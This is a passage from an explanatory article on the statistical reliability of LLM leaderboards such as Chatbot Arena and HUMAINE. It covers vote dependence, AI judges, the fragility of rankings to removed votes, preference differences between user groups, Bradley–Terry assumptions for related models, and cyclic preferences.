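All these calculations depend on the number of independent observations, which may be smaller than the number of votes. One person may cast many votes, and several votes from one long conversation may depend on the same misunderstanding. If each user casts ten votes and any two votes by the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times what it would be with independent votes. A hundred thousand such votes then give about as much precision as 53,000 independent ones.

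Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show that the choice of what counts as one observation can change whether models' ranks are distinguishable. They used results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. For each subject they took 100 questions, each in 100 wordings, which gave 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the intervals were so narrow that all the models had distinct ranks. When they treated each subject as one observation, the intervals widened and overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

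Both analyses used the same answers and found the same average gaps. The first gives the models' order on these particular questions, but the second also estimates how that order might change with a different selection of subjects. When the researchers treated each wording as one observation, the result looked much like the first analysis, even after they cut the wordings to 57 to match the number of subjects. The models' relative performance therefore varied much more by subject than by wording.

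Someone choosing a model for a new task may care less about its average rank than about its rank on that task. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini construct an interval for that rank. They calculate a rank interval for each known task, sort the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and cut off some of the extremes. With 47 MMLU subjects, the interval ran from the 12th lowest of the lower ends to the 36th lowest of the upper ends. If the new task comes from the same population as the known ones, the interval has a guaranteed chance of containing the model's rank on it.

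The guarantee in that example was only 45%. The researchers checked the intervals on ten held-out subjects, and every model reached that level. A stronger guarantee would need wider intervals. More data on each task can narrow them only up to a point, because a model that is second on some tasks and twelfth on others will have a wide interval even if each of those ranks is certain. On TabArena, a leaderboard of prediction methods for data in tables, two methods had identical intervals for new tasks, even though one had wide rank intervals on most of the 51 datasets and the other had precise ranks on some datasets and uncertain ones on others.

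### Replacing human votes with AI judges

Letting another AI model judge the answers might solve the shortage of votes. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 12 models, using votes from Chatbot Arena's first year. Each of the 14,947 comparisons had one human vote and verdicts from three AI judges, including GPT-4.

Their method combines many AI verdicts with a small number of human votes. In its simplest form, a model's estimated win rate is

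AI win rate on all comparisons + average of (human vote − AI verdict) on the comparisons that have both

The AI verdicts reduce the noise, and the second term corrects for any systematic difference between the judge and human voters. The researchers then build one region that contains all 12 true win rates with a chosen probability. They rank one model above another only if it has the higher win rate at every point in the region.

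They drew 6,336 comparisons at random, 1,000 times, and used the human votes on all of them as the baseline. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the most likely rank differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. After they added human votes for 990 of the comparisons, it differed for 3. The ranks from GPT-4 alone were also more certain. More verdicts made the intervals narrower, but around GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. The models and judges are long out of date, and today's judges may agree with people more closely, but they can still be checked the same way.

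### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues instead tested how fragile rankings are by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm that the leader changed.

Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, a user had preferred a far weaker model to one of them. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. Rankings in other arenas were somewhat more robust. It took 28 removals out of 29,845 votes to change the leader on image questions, and 61 out of 24,469 on search. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges,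 it took 92 out of 3,355.

In a large dataset, removing a tiny fraction of votes, chosen with hindsight, can overturn even a statistically sound result. Suppose two models meet n times and the leader's advantage only just passes a 95% significance test. Removing about 1.96 × √n of its wins would erase the lead. That is 196 votes out of 10,000, or 2%, but 1,960 out of a million, or 0.2%. The number of votes removed is therefore more informative than the fraction. Removing two votes out of tens of thousands can swap the two GPT-4 versions only because their scores are almost identical, and a partial order wouldn't have ranked such a pair.

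Deleting votes at random affects the top rank much less. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials on one dataset and in every trial on the other eight.

Using intervals makes a ranking harder to change. Under Arena's interval-based ranks, it took 29 removals instead of two to change which models shared first place. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the lower model must overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlap. Across seven datasets and several kinds of change to the votes, this took 13 times as many changes on average as swapping two neighbours. In the 57,477 votes, reversing places 22 and 23 this clearly took 19 deletions instead of 2. On a web development arena, reversing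 places 12 and 13 took 342 instead of 3.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed whole models, as happens when an operator drops a retired model's battles. Removing the most influential model took out 6% of the 57,477 votes and changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. A model can thus gain or lose rank when another model is removed, even if its own answers receive no new votes.

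### Errors that the intervals leave out

Confidence intervals account for chance in which votes came in, but not for errors in the voting process or in the formula that turns votes into scores.

Selective reporting is one such error. A developer can test several versions of a model privately and release the one with the highest score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each score is uncertain by ±10 points. The highest score will then be about 8 points above the true value on average. If the votes used to select that version also count towards its published score, the published interval will be centred too high, because the calculation doesn't account for the selection. Votes cast after the release would gradually correct this.

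Manipulated votes also move the centre of the interval, and the calculation treats them like any others.

Bradley–Terry may also fail to describe the votes. The formula can give A a higher score than B because A does better against the rest of the field, even if voters who compare the two directly prefer B by 55 to 45. With enough votes, the procedure will rank A above B with high confidence. The interval for the gap between their fitted scores will be correct, but the ranking will still be wrong about which of the two models people prefer.

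## When groups of users or kinds of task reverse the order

If two groups of users disagree about two models, more votes make each group's preference more certain but do nothing to reconcile them.

### A pooled ranking depends on who votes

Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B by 60 to 40, and novelists prefer B by 65 to 35. Both groups have voted thousands of times, so neither preference is a matter of luck. If programmers cast a share s of the votes, A's share of the pooled vote is

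0.60 × s + 0.35 × (1 − s)

This is a weighted average of the two groups' preferences, and the weights are simply how many votes each group happened to cast.

| Programmers' share of votes | A's pooled share | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55.0% | A leads by 35 points |
| 70% | 52.5% | A leads by 17 points |
| 60% | 50.0% | tie |
| 50% | 47.5% | B leads by 17 points |
| 30% | 42.5% | B leads by 53 points |

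With 10,000 votes, the standard error of the pooled share is half a percentage point, so 52.5% and 47.5% are each five standard errors from a tie. An operator could report A as a clear winner one month and B another, even though neither the models nor anyone's taste had changed.

The same applies to a whole leaderboard. If every pair of models gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by their average win rates, and each model's average win rate is again a weighted average over the groups.

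The operator of an open site doesn't choose these weights. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by topic and found that about 30% concerned software development or AI. More than a thousand were just greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons.

Another arena, compar:IA, which the French government opened to the public in October 2024, has different users. About 89% of its prompts are in French, schools and universities use it widely, and science and education make up almost a third of its topics. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn that the arena's ranks depend on the prompts, the user population and who chooses to take part.

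*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared its ranking with Arena's for 49 models that appear on both. The rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical orders. It was 0.78 for 40 models when the comparison used only Arena's French votes, so language doesn't explain the gap. The correlation was still only 0.81 after both rankings were adjusted for style, so a taste for bold type and lists doesn't explain it either. The remaining explanations are other differences between the voters and their prompts, differences in the sites' rules, and chance.

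### When the groups agree but the pooled votes say the opposite

In the example of programmers and novelists, the groups really disagree. Simpson's paradox is a different problem, in which the option that does better in every subgroup does worse in the combined data (*Simpson's Paradox*, 2021).

Direct votes between two models can't produce it. If both groups prefer A to B, the pooled vote is an average of two shares above 50% and must itself be above 50%. But most of the evidence on a leaderboard is indirect. Suppose A and B never meet, and each plays a third model, C, on two kinds of prompt:

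| | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts | 80 wins in 100 | 630 wins in 900 |
| Writing prompts | 360 wins in 900 | 30 wins in 100 |
| All prompts | 440 wins in 1,000 | 660 wins in 1,000 |

A beats C more often than B does on both coding (80% against 70%) and writing (40% against 30%). Separate fits put A ahead of B by 94 points on coding and 77 on writing, but the pooled fit puts B ahead by 157. B comes out ahead only because most of its matches against C were on coding prompts, where C is weak. Collecting a hundred times as many votes in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

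Random pairing protects an arena from this problem at any one time because the same crowd judges every model, but the protection weakens over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the people who vote on Arena change, and that the platform alters how often it shows each model as models are added and removed. The leaderboard may then use shared opponents to compare a model that got most of its votes from one year's users with a model judged by another year's users. Arena's weights don't correct for this because they even out the matchups, not the mix of people voting in each.

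Fitting the groups separately, or showing each model equally often to each group, would fix this. With 500 battles of each kind per model, A would win 60% of its votes against C and B would win 50%. A partial order based on the results within each group would rank A above B here, but would leave the pair in the example of programmers and novelists unranked.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

Arena's public data don't show who cast each vote, so we can't use them to check whether old and young users disagree. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, built a leaderboard called HUMAINE to find out. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report the votes of 23,404 people in the US and the UK on 28 models. They recruited for 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and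 five in the UK. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and then picked the better one overall and on four narrower questions.

A person belongs to several of these groups at once, so the analysis has to separate their effects. It does this by adding them up:

model's score for a voter = overall score + (age effect + ethnicity effect + politics effect) / √3

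The fit pulls group effects towards zero unless the votes support them. It then averages the scores over the US and UK populations using census data.

Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older users and ranked first among them in both countries.

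Some of this movement in rank must be due to chance. A group with 2,000 comparisons has only about 140 per model, and 140 votes on their own would leave a score uncertain by almost 60 points either way. But the recruited groups were similar in size, so chance should affect ranks about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real, though chance may explain much of the shift for ethnicity and politics.

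The study also contains good evidence for a single winner. Gemini had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, and the results put it first on all five questions, though the paper's discussion contradicts this by naming DeepSeek V3 as the leader on communication style. Several models behind Gemini and DeepSeek had closely overlapping intervals.

The 95.6% describes the average voter, so it is compatible with young Americans, a minority of the population, preferring Magistral. A partial order that required every age group to agree would leave Gemini and Magistral unranked against each other, but it could still put Gemini above most of the other 26 models.

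HUMAINE and Arena show a much bigger reversal. Magistral was among the leaders in HUMAINE, but the same version came last of 52 models in a ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted to public Arena votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first in both. Age can't account for a drop that large. HUMAINE's participants mostly looked for information, often about health, sport or cooking, and had to keep talking for three turns, so the tasks and procedure differed as well as the people.

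### Language

Moondra and colleagues make the strongest claim about group differences on Arena, concluding that the global ranking is largely misleading and that voters who share a language mostly agree. They divided about 89,000 decisive votes and 19,000 ties by language, language family, type of task and combinations of these, and fitted a separate ranking to each of 388 groups. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok 4, third globally, came last in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

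Several of the figures behind this conclusion don't support it. For example, 72% of decisive votes "cancel", meaning that another voter chose the other model of the same pair. But votes cancel at that rate whenever pairs split 64 to 36 on average, and a single population with moderate preferences would produce such splits without any disagreement between groups.

The paper also claims that the top 50 models are indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 53%. It derives this from a 50-point gap on Arena's website. On the scale the paper states, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, 50 points give 57%. The 53% comes from a conversion table that uses e (about 2.718) where the scale uses 10. The paper's own fitted scores are also much further apart, at 1,144 for first place and 876 for fiftieth, a gap that gives first place an expected 82% of the vote against fiftieth. Even a narrow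 preference can be distinguished with enough votes, and Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals separated many pairs in the same public data.

The main evidence is the spread between the highest and lowest score in each group's ranking. According to the paper, grouping by language makes this spread about a hundred times larger, which it interprets as a sign of agreement. But the global spread is 277 points, and a hundred times that would mean odds of more than 10³⁰ to one that people prefer the best model to the worst, whichever conversion from points to odds is used. No group of people agrees that strongly.

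Small samples do produce such numbers. The paper includes any group with at least 50 votes. Fifty votes among 52 models give each model about two battles, and a model that wins both has no finite best-fitting score, so the computer stops at some very large number. Consistent with this explanation, the ten task groups, which average more than 10,000 votes each, had much smaller spreads than the groups that combine a language with a task.

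The paper compares the language groups with random groups, which have smaller spreads. This could settle the matter if the groups are the same size, but the paper doesn't state how large the random groups are. If they are larger than the language groups, they should have smaller spreads even if language makes no difference.

The paper also reports that the rankings for languages and language families predict their own groups' votes far better than the global ranking does, but it tests each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. In the smallest groups, which have about as many scores to fit as votes, a ranking can match nearly all the votes, including chance variation. The rankings for tasks, which are fitted to far more votes, did about as well as the global one. A fair test would use each ranking to predict votes left out of the fitting.

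One result in the paper, however, suggests that speakers of rare languages don't have very different preferences from speakers of common ones. Among languages with at least 100 votes, the global ranking fits votes in rare languages about as well as votes in common ones, even though the common languages dominate the ranking.

These rankings therefore can't show how often the order reverses, though some models may still be worse in Arabic than in English.

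### Small portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global list with a portfolio, a handful of rankings chosen so that most votes agree with at least one. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner a probability of at least 1 − λ, where λ is the tolerated error. The simplest way to build a portfolio is to keep adding the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same tolerance. With λ at 0.35, the five were for Thai prompts, creative prompts in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian.

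This measure is too easy to satisfy, because it picks the best ranking for each vote after the vote is known. A portfolio made of any list with wide gaps between the scores and the same list upside down would cover every vote, even if all the voters flipped coins, because one of the two lists confidently predicts whichever choice a voter makes. The extreme rankings fitted to small groups work in much the same way. With λ at 0.05, seven of them covered 95% of votes, though nobody can predict individual votes with that accuracy. The measure also doesn't require the matching ranking to be the one for the voter's own language, so a French speaker's vote counts as covered if the Thai ranking happens to match it.

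The underlying idea still holds despite these problems. Three of the top five models in the global ranking were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a user who didn't like the first would have gained little by trying the others. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) also considers a user who tries the top three models, and looks for lists that represent different tastes. To test a portfolio properly, one would use the user's language and task to choose a ranking before seeing the vote, then score that ranking on new votes.

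### Kinds of task and individual users

There is better evidence that the order changes with the task, because the groups are larger. Jung and colleagues compared the overall ranking with rankings for 53 categories of prompt. The rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but only 0.70 for web front ends and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

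The clearest case is MiniMax M1, a Chinese model that ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics. It won 138 of its 168 decided battles in mathematics, which differed from its record elsewhere by more than eight standard errors. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a Bonferroni correction for all 2,809 comparisons (53 models in 53 categories) would require only about 4.3 standard errors. The evidence for other reversals in the study is weaker. Kimi K2, for example, fell 16 places on prompts about political and historical disputes, but that result is based on few votes.

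Among leading models, the task may matter less. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) tried to learn from Arena votes which of five heavily compared models people prefer for each category of prompt, but its predictions were hardly better than random guessing. The models' order may rarely change with the category, or 3,325 comparisons may have been too few to show how it does.

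*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) divides the voters further, down to single people, by fitting a ranking to each of 115 early Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation with the global ranking was only 0.04, and the paper concludes that many users have fundamentally different preferences. With Elo ratings, however, the same votes gave a correlation of 0.43. How far people agree can't depend on the formula, so much of the apparent disagreement is noise from scarce data. When 25 votes are spread among 20 models, each model gets two or three battles, from which Bradley–Terry can produce enormous scores, while Elo moves a rating by at most 32 points per vote.

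### Ranking only what every group agrees on

An operator who doesn't want the order to depend on the mix of voters can rank A above B only if every group does. For direct votes, this is the same as requiring A to win the pooled vote whatever the groups' shares are. If A gets more than 50% of the vote in every group, any weighted average of those percentages is also above 50%. But if even one group prefers B, B wins the pooled vote when that group has nearly all the weight.

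An operator can relax the rule by limiting the range of weights. In the opening example, A leads if programmers cast more than 60% of the votes. If their share could be anything from 0 to 100%, the operator can't rank either model above the other. But if the operator knows that programmers make up between 20% and 50% of the intended audience, B leads throughout that range and can be ranked above A.

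To apply the strict rule to real votes, the operator tests the pair in each group and ranks A above B if A wins every test. The operator doesn't need to correct for the number of groups. If some group doesn't actually prefer A, A can be falsely ranked above B only by winning that group's test by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time in a two-sided 95% test. The operator still needs to correct for the number of pairs.

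The difficulty is that the order empties as groups multiply. Suppose each group independently has the same chance of sharing the usual order of a pair. The chance that all of them rank the pair the same way is then:

| Chance for one group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups | 22 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 91% | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| 90% | 82% | 59% | 35% | 10% |

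Real groups overlap and resemble each other, which would slow this loss, but limited data speed it up. If A is better in every group and each test has an 80% chance of detecting that, all the tests succeed 33% of the time with five groups and less than 1% of the time with 22. Combining characteristics also quickly shrinks the groups. When Petrova and colleagues divided their participants by age, ethnicity and politics together, the median group had 105 observations, and only 26 observations came from Black supporters of the party Reform UK.

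A more lenient rule would rank A above B if the pooled votes favor A and no group reliably prefers B. Small groups then couldn't block a ranking merely by being small, but the rule would count a group with no reliable preference as agreeing. The result may also fail to be a partial order. A group might slightly prefer B to A and C to B, with neither difference reliable, and yet reliably prefer C to A. The rule could then place A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

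Either way, somebody has to define the groups. Arena can sort votes by language and topic without asking users anything, but sorting them by users' age or politics would require a survey. Defining topics also takes judgement. Jung and colleagues had a language model propose their categories, then added a tenth of the higher-level ones by hand and moved 13% of the underlying clusters of prompts.

These choices matter because, under the strict rule, one dissenting group is enough to leave two models unordered. A company whose model trails a rival needs to find only one group that prefers its model, and with hundreds of languages, topics and combinations, some group will do so by chance. A carefully chosen split can even reverse the order in every group. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) gives the conditions under which data that favour A can be divided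 into two parts that both favour B, each at a chosen level of confidence. This can happen with win rates against other models, but not with direct votes between A and B. An operator can guard against both problems by fixing the groups before looking at the votes and requiring a minimum size for each.

### The case for an average user

The strict rule ignores the size of each group and the strength of its preference. Suppose one group, with 95% of users, prefers A by 70 to 30, and the other 5% prefer B by 52 to 48. The rule leaves the pair unranked, although A wins 69% of the pooled vote and is the obvious recommendation for a user we know nothing about. A company that must choose one model for all its customers also needs an average.

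Most users may lose little by using the model that is best on average, even if another suits them better. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, formatting and particular models, and how much these tastes vary. It then simulated 1,000 users choosing among ten models. For 53% of them, the best model was not Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average user's favourite. Yet giving every user their own best model beat giving everyone Gemini only 55% of the time. Since the other 47% of users keep Gemini, those who switch would prefer their new model's answer in about 59% of cases.

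Even these estimates of the differences may be too high, because they treat each vote as coming from a different person. A user who wants long answers on Monday and short ones on Tuesday is counted as two people with different tastes.

Personal taste counted for more when the simulation used each user's preferences to choose among all ten models' answers. The chosen answer beat Gemini's usual answer 65% of the time. But choosing among ten answers from Gemini alone reached 61%, so much of the gain came from having several answers to choose from. Telling Gemini what the user likes did even better, at 68% on a sample of 100 prompts, though 42% of the improvement over a fresh Gemini answer came from how users value links. If people disagree mainly about links, tables and emoji, they can ask the model at the top of the average list for the style they want, but that wouldn't help if the model is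 bad at mathematics or Arabic.

An overall ranking still depends on whose preferences it averages. HUMAINE's covers adults in two countries, weighted by census data, and readers can judge whether that population resembles their own users. Arena's pooled ranking covers whoever visited the site, weighted by how often they voted.

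## Does one score per model fit the votes?

Even with enough votes from the right mix of users, a ranking can be unsound, because Bradley–Terry also assumes that one score per model can reproduce how often each model beats each of the others.

### What a single score promises

Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds add up along any chain of models:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

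Odds multiply, so if A beats B by 3 to 2 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then A must beat C by 3 to 1, or 75% of the time.

This additivity rule is the two-option form of Luce's 1959 choice axiom. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a set of scores can reproduce the votes if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. We can construct the scores by giving one model a score of zero and every other model the total log-odds along a chain from it to the first. Any chain will do, because if every loop sums to zero, all chains between two models give the same total. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this with exchange rates. If changing dollars into euros, euros into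 yen and yen back into dollars doesn't return the original amount, the currencies have no consistent values.

The condition can fail while the models still have a clear order, or it can fail because they have none:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log-odds round the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fit | 60% | 60% | 69% | 0 |
| Clear order, wrong odds | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Cycle | 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.22 |

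In the second row, A beats B and C, and B beats C. With equal numbers of votes per pair, Bradley–Terry ranks the three correctly but predicts that A beats B and B beats C about 57% of the time each, and that A beats C about 63% of the time. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo scores can fail to recover the order even in some simple games that have one.

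Xing gives an example of this with Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats both B and C by 52.5 to 47.5, and B beats C by 62 to 38. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority. But with equal numbers of votes per pair, Bradley–Terry ranks models by their average win rate, which is 52.5% for A and about 55% for B. It therefore puts B about 11 points above A, although voters who compare the two prefer A.

Xing attributes such uneven odds to limited attention. Voters may see at once that C's code doesn't run but overlook a subtle mistake in B's answer. A nearly even vote can then mean either that two answers are about equally good or that the difference between them is hard to notice.

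### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the additivity rule on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They suspected that it would fail for related models. Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs into four kinds: two versions of one model (such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4), two sizes of one generation (such as Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters), other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then added a multiplier k to the formula:

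log-odds(A over B) = k × (a − b)

For unrelated pairs, k is 1. A higher k means that votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. They estimated k from 1.14 million votes, leaving out ties and pairs with few votes:

| Kind of pair | Multiplier k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

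A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%. The larger Llama 3, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

Choice theorists have expected this kind of failure since 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu criticised Luce's axiom with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. In a later version, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, so each option should get a third of the trips. In reality, the car would keep half and the buses would share the other half.

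The same thing affects choices between two options. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a broken link. Almost everyone who notices the link will prefer the other answer. But each of the two might win about half the votes against a very different third answer, because that choice is a matter of taste. Bradley–Terry would then give the two answers nearly the same score and predict a nearly even vote between them.

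We can express this by treating each voter's liking for a model as the model's score plus a random personal taste. If two models are alike, a voter's tastes for them are correlated and largely cancel out in a direct comparison. With a correlation of ρ for related models and ρ₀ for unrelated ones, the multiplier is approximately

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

If tastes for unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions of one model.

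Xing's explanation seems to predict the opposite for these pairs. Near-copies should be hard to tell apart, so limited attention should make votes between them less decisive. Voters do declare more ties between versions of one model (44% of votes, compared with 35% between unrelated models), but when they choose a winner, they agree with each other more than the scores predict.

The multipliers therefore depend on how ties are counted. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, as Arena does, they fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Timing matters much less. New models often meet their predecessors soon after release, when the voters and the other models may differ from those of later months, but giving every model a separate score for each week hardly changed the multipliers. Unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so a shared release date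 doesn't produce the effect.

A smaller set of votes from 2025, on 53 newer models, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. These are consistent with the earlier results but much less certain. In this set, similar wording predicted decisive votes so well that knowing the models' families added almost nothing, although the families still added information in votes from 2024.

Arena's votes can't test Luce's full axiom, because users see only two answers at a time. Bakshi and colleagues tested it with four AI judges, which chose between two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. They measured the odds of the judges choosing model A over model B when the third option was a relative of B, and again when it was an unrelated model of similar strength. Under the axiom, the odds would be the same. With the relative present, A's log-odds against B were 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), or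 about 2.5 percentage points in an even contest. The relative took votes mainly from B, as in the bus example.

Much of this shift may arise from pooling prompts. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so a model competes with a related model mostly on prompts the related model would otherwise have won. Comparing the odds within each prompt gave an average shift of only 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

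### Wrong odds, almost the same order

Correcting for related models hardly changes Arena's ranking. On the large dataset, the rank correlation between the corrected and uncorrected lists was 0.9999. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. The effect is small because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. A correction based on answer similarity moved scores by up to 21 points in the 2025 data, mostly for models whose answers were unlike those of other models.

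A positive multiplier k can't reverse a pair by itself, because k × (a − b) is positive whenever a is greater than b. At k = 1.37, it makes related models easier to rank from direct votes. The information in each decisive vote grows with k², so a related pair needs only about half as many votes as an unrelated pair with the same gap in scores.

The wrong odds do matter if an operator wants to rank models only when the lead exceeds some minimum, or if a lab wants to know how often users prefer its new version to the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points. When they used votes against other models instead, the estimate stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes they added. Direct votes avoid this error, but a correction learned from old votes may not, because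 the 2024 multipliers didn't reliably improve the predicted odds between related models in the 2025 data.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) allows for correlations between models without specifying in advance which ones are related. It fits 30 versions of the scoring formula to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 models, where 20.4% of the votes were ties. Some versions let the spread of voters' tastes differ between pairs of models, so that votes are decisive for a pair with a small spread. Others change how the formula handles ties.

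In one standard approach to ties, a voter calls a tie whenever the difference between two answers falls below a threshold that is the same for every pair. This fitted the ties badly, with errors of more than 10%. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold vary with the models being compared, which cut the errors about a hundredfold. The correction by Bakshi and colleagues improved predictions of new votes, and almost all of the improvement came from predicting ties.

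The top of the ranking was stable across Ameli and colleagues' formulas, but models lower down moved more. The order depended more on whether a formula allowed for correlations between models than on how it treated ties. Confidence intervals from any one formula don't include the uncertainty about which formula to use. An operator could account for it by fitting several plausible formulas and ranking model A above model B only if all of them do. The result is always a partial order, for the same reason as when several groups of users must agree.

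### How majority votes form a cycle

A cycle is a more basic problem, because no formula can recover an order that doesn't exist. It can arise even if every voter has a perfectly consistent ranking. Take three equally large groups:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison therefore has a two-thirds majority, and the majorities form a cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox. The log-odds for each comparison are 0.69, so they sum to 2.08 around the cycle.

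Jiang and colleagues note that a single person can produce the same pattern by using several criteria. If the ranking is A > B > C for accuracy, B > C > A for style and C > A > B for brevity, someone who always picks the answer that wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The groups can differ in size, but the cycle disappears once one has more than half the voters, because that group then decides every comparison. Real voters are also less consistent than those in the example. If each voter chooses the model their group prefers only 60% of the time, the two-thirds majorities shrink to 53.3%. Detecting a majority that small with 80% power takes about 1,800 direct votes for each pair of models.

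A partial order can't express this cycle, but a separate ranking for each group would, if the operator knows each voter's group.

Cycles are well known in games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of non-transitivity among Go programs and among human chess players, for whom Elo ratings were designed.

### Measuring cyclic structure

Jiang and colleagues' method, known as HodgeRank, measures how much of a set of comparisons a single list can explain. It chooses the scores that minimise

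sum over pairs of w × [log-odds(A over B) − (a − b)]²

where w is the weight of each pair, such as its number of votes. The differences between the fitted scores are the consistent part of the data, and what remains is the cyclic part. Xing's example splits as follows when all three pairs have equal weight:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
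| B over C | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| C over A | −0.10 | −0.27 | 0.17 |

The log-odds sum to 0.50 around the loop, and the method spreads this sum equally over the three comparisons. The size of each part is the sum of its squared values. By this measure, the cyclic part makes up 31% of the data here, even though the majorities contain no cycle. For the three equal groups above, it makes up 100%. A large cyclic part shows that scores fit badly, but one has to check the majorities directly to see whether they form a cycle.

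HodgeRank also separates inconsistencies within groups of three models from those that appear only in longer loops, where some of the models have never been compared directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency is within groups of three, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may mean little even though the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th is reliable. A partial order can represent this by ranking the distant items and leaving neighbours unranked relative to each other.

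Xing applied the method to the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues also used. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the data. Chance would produce some cyclic part even if Bradley–Terry were exactly true, so Xing fitted that model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was at least as large as the observed one in less than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

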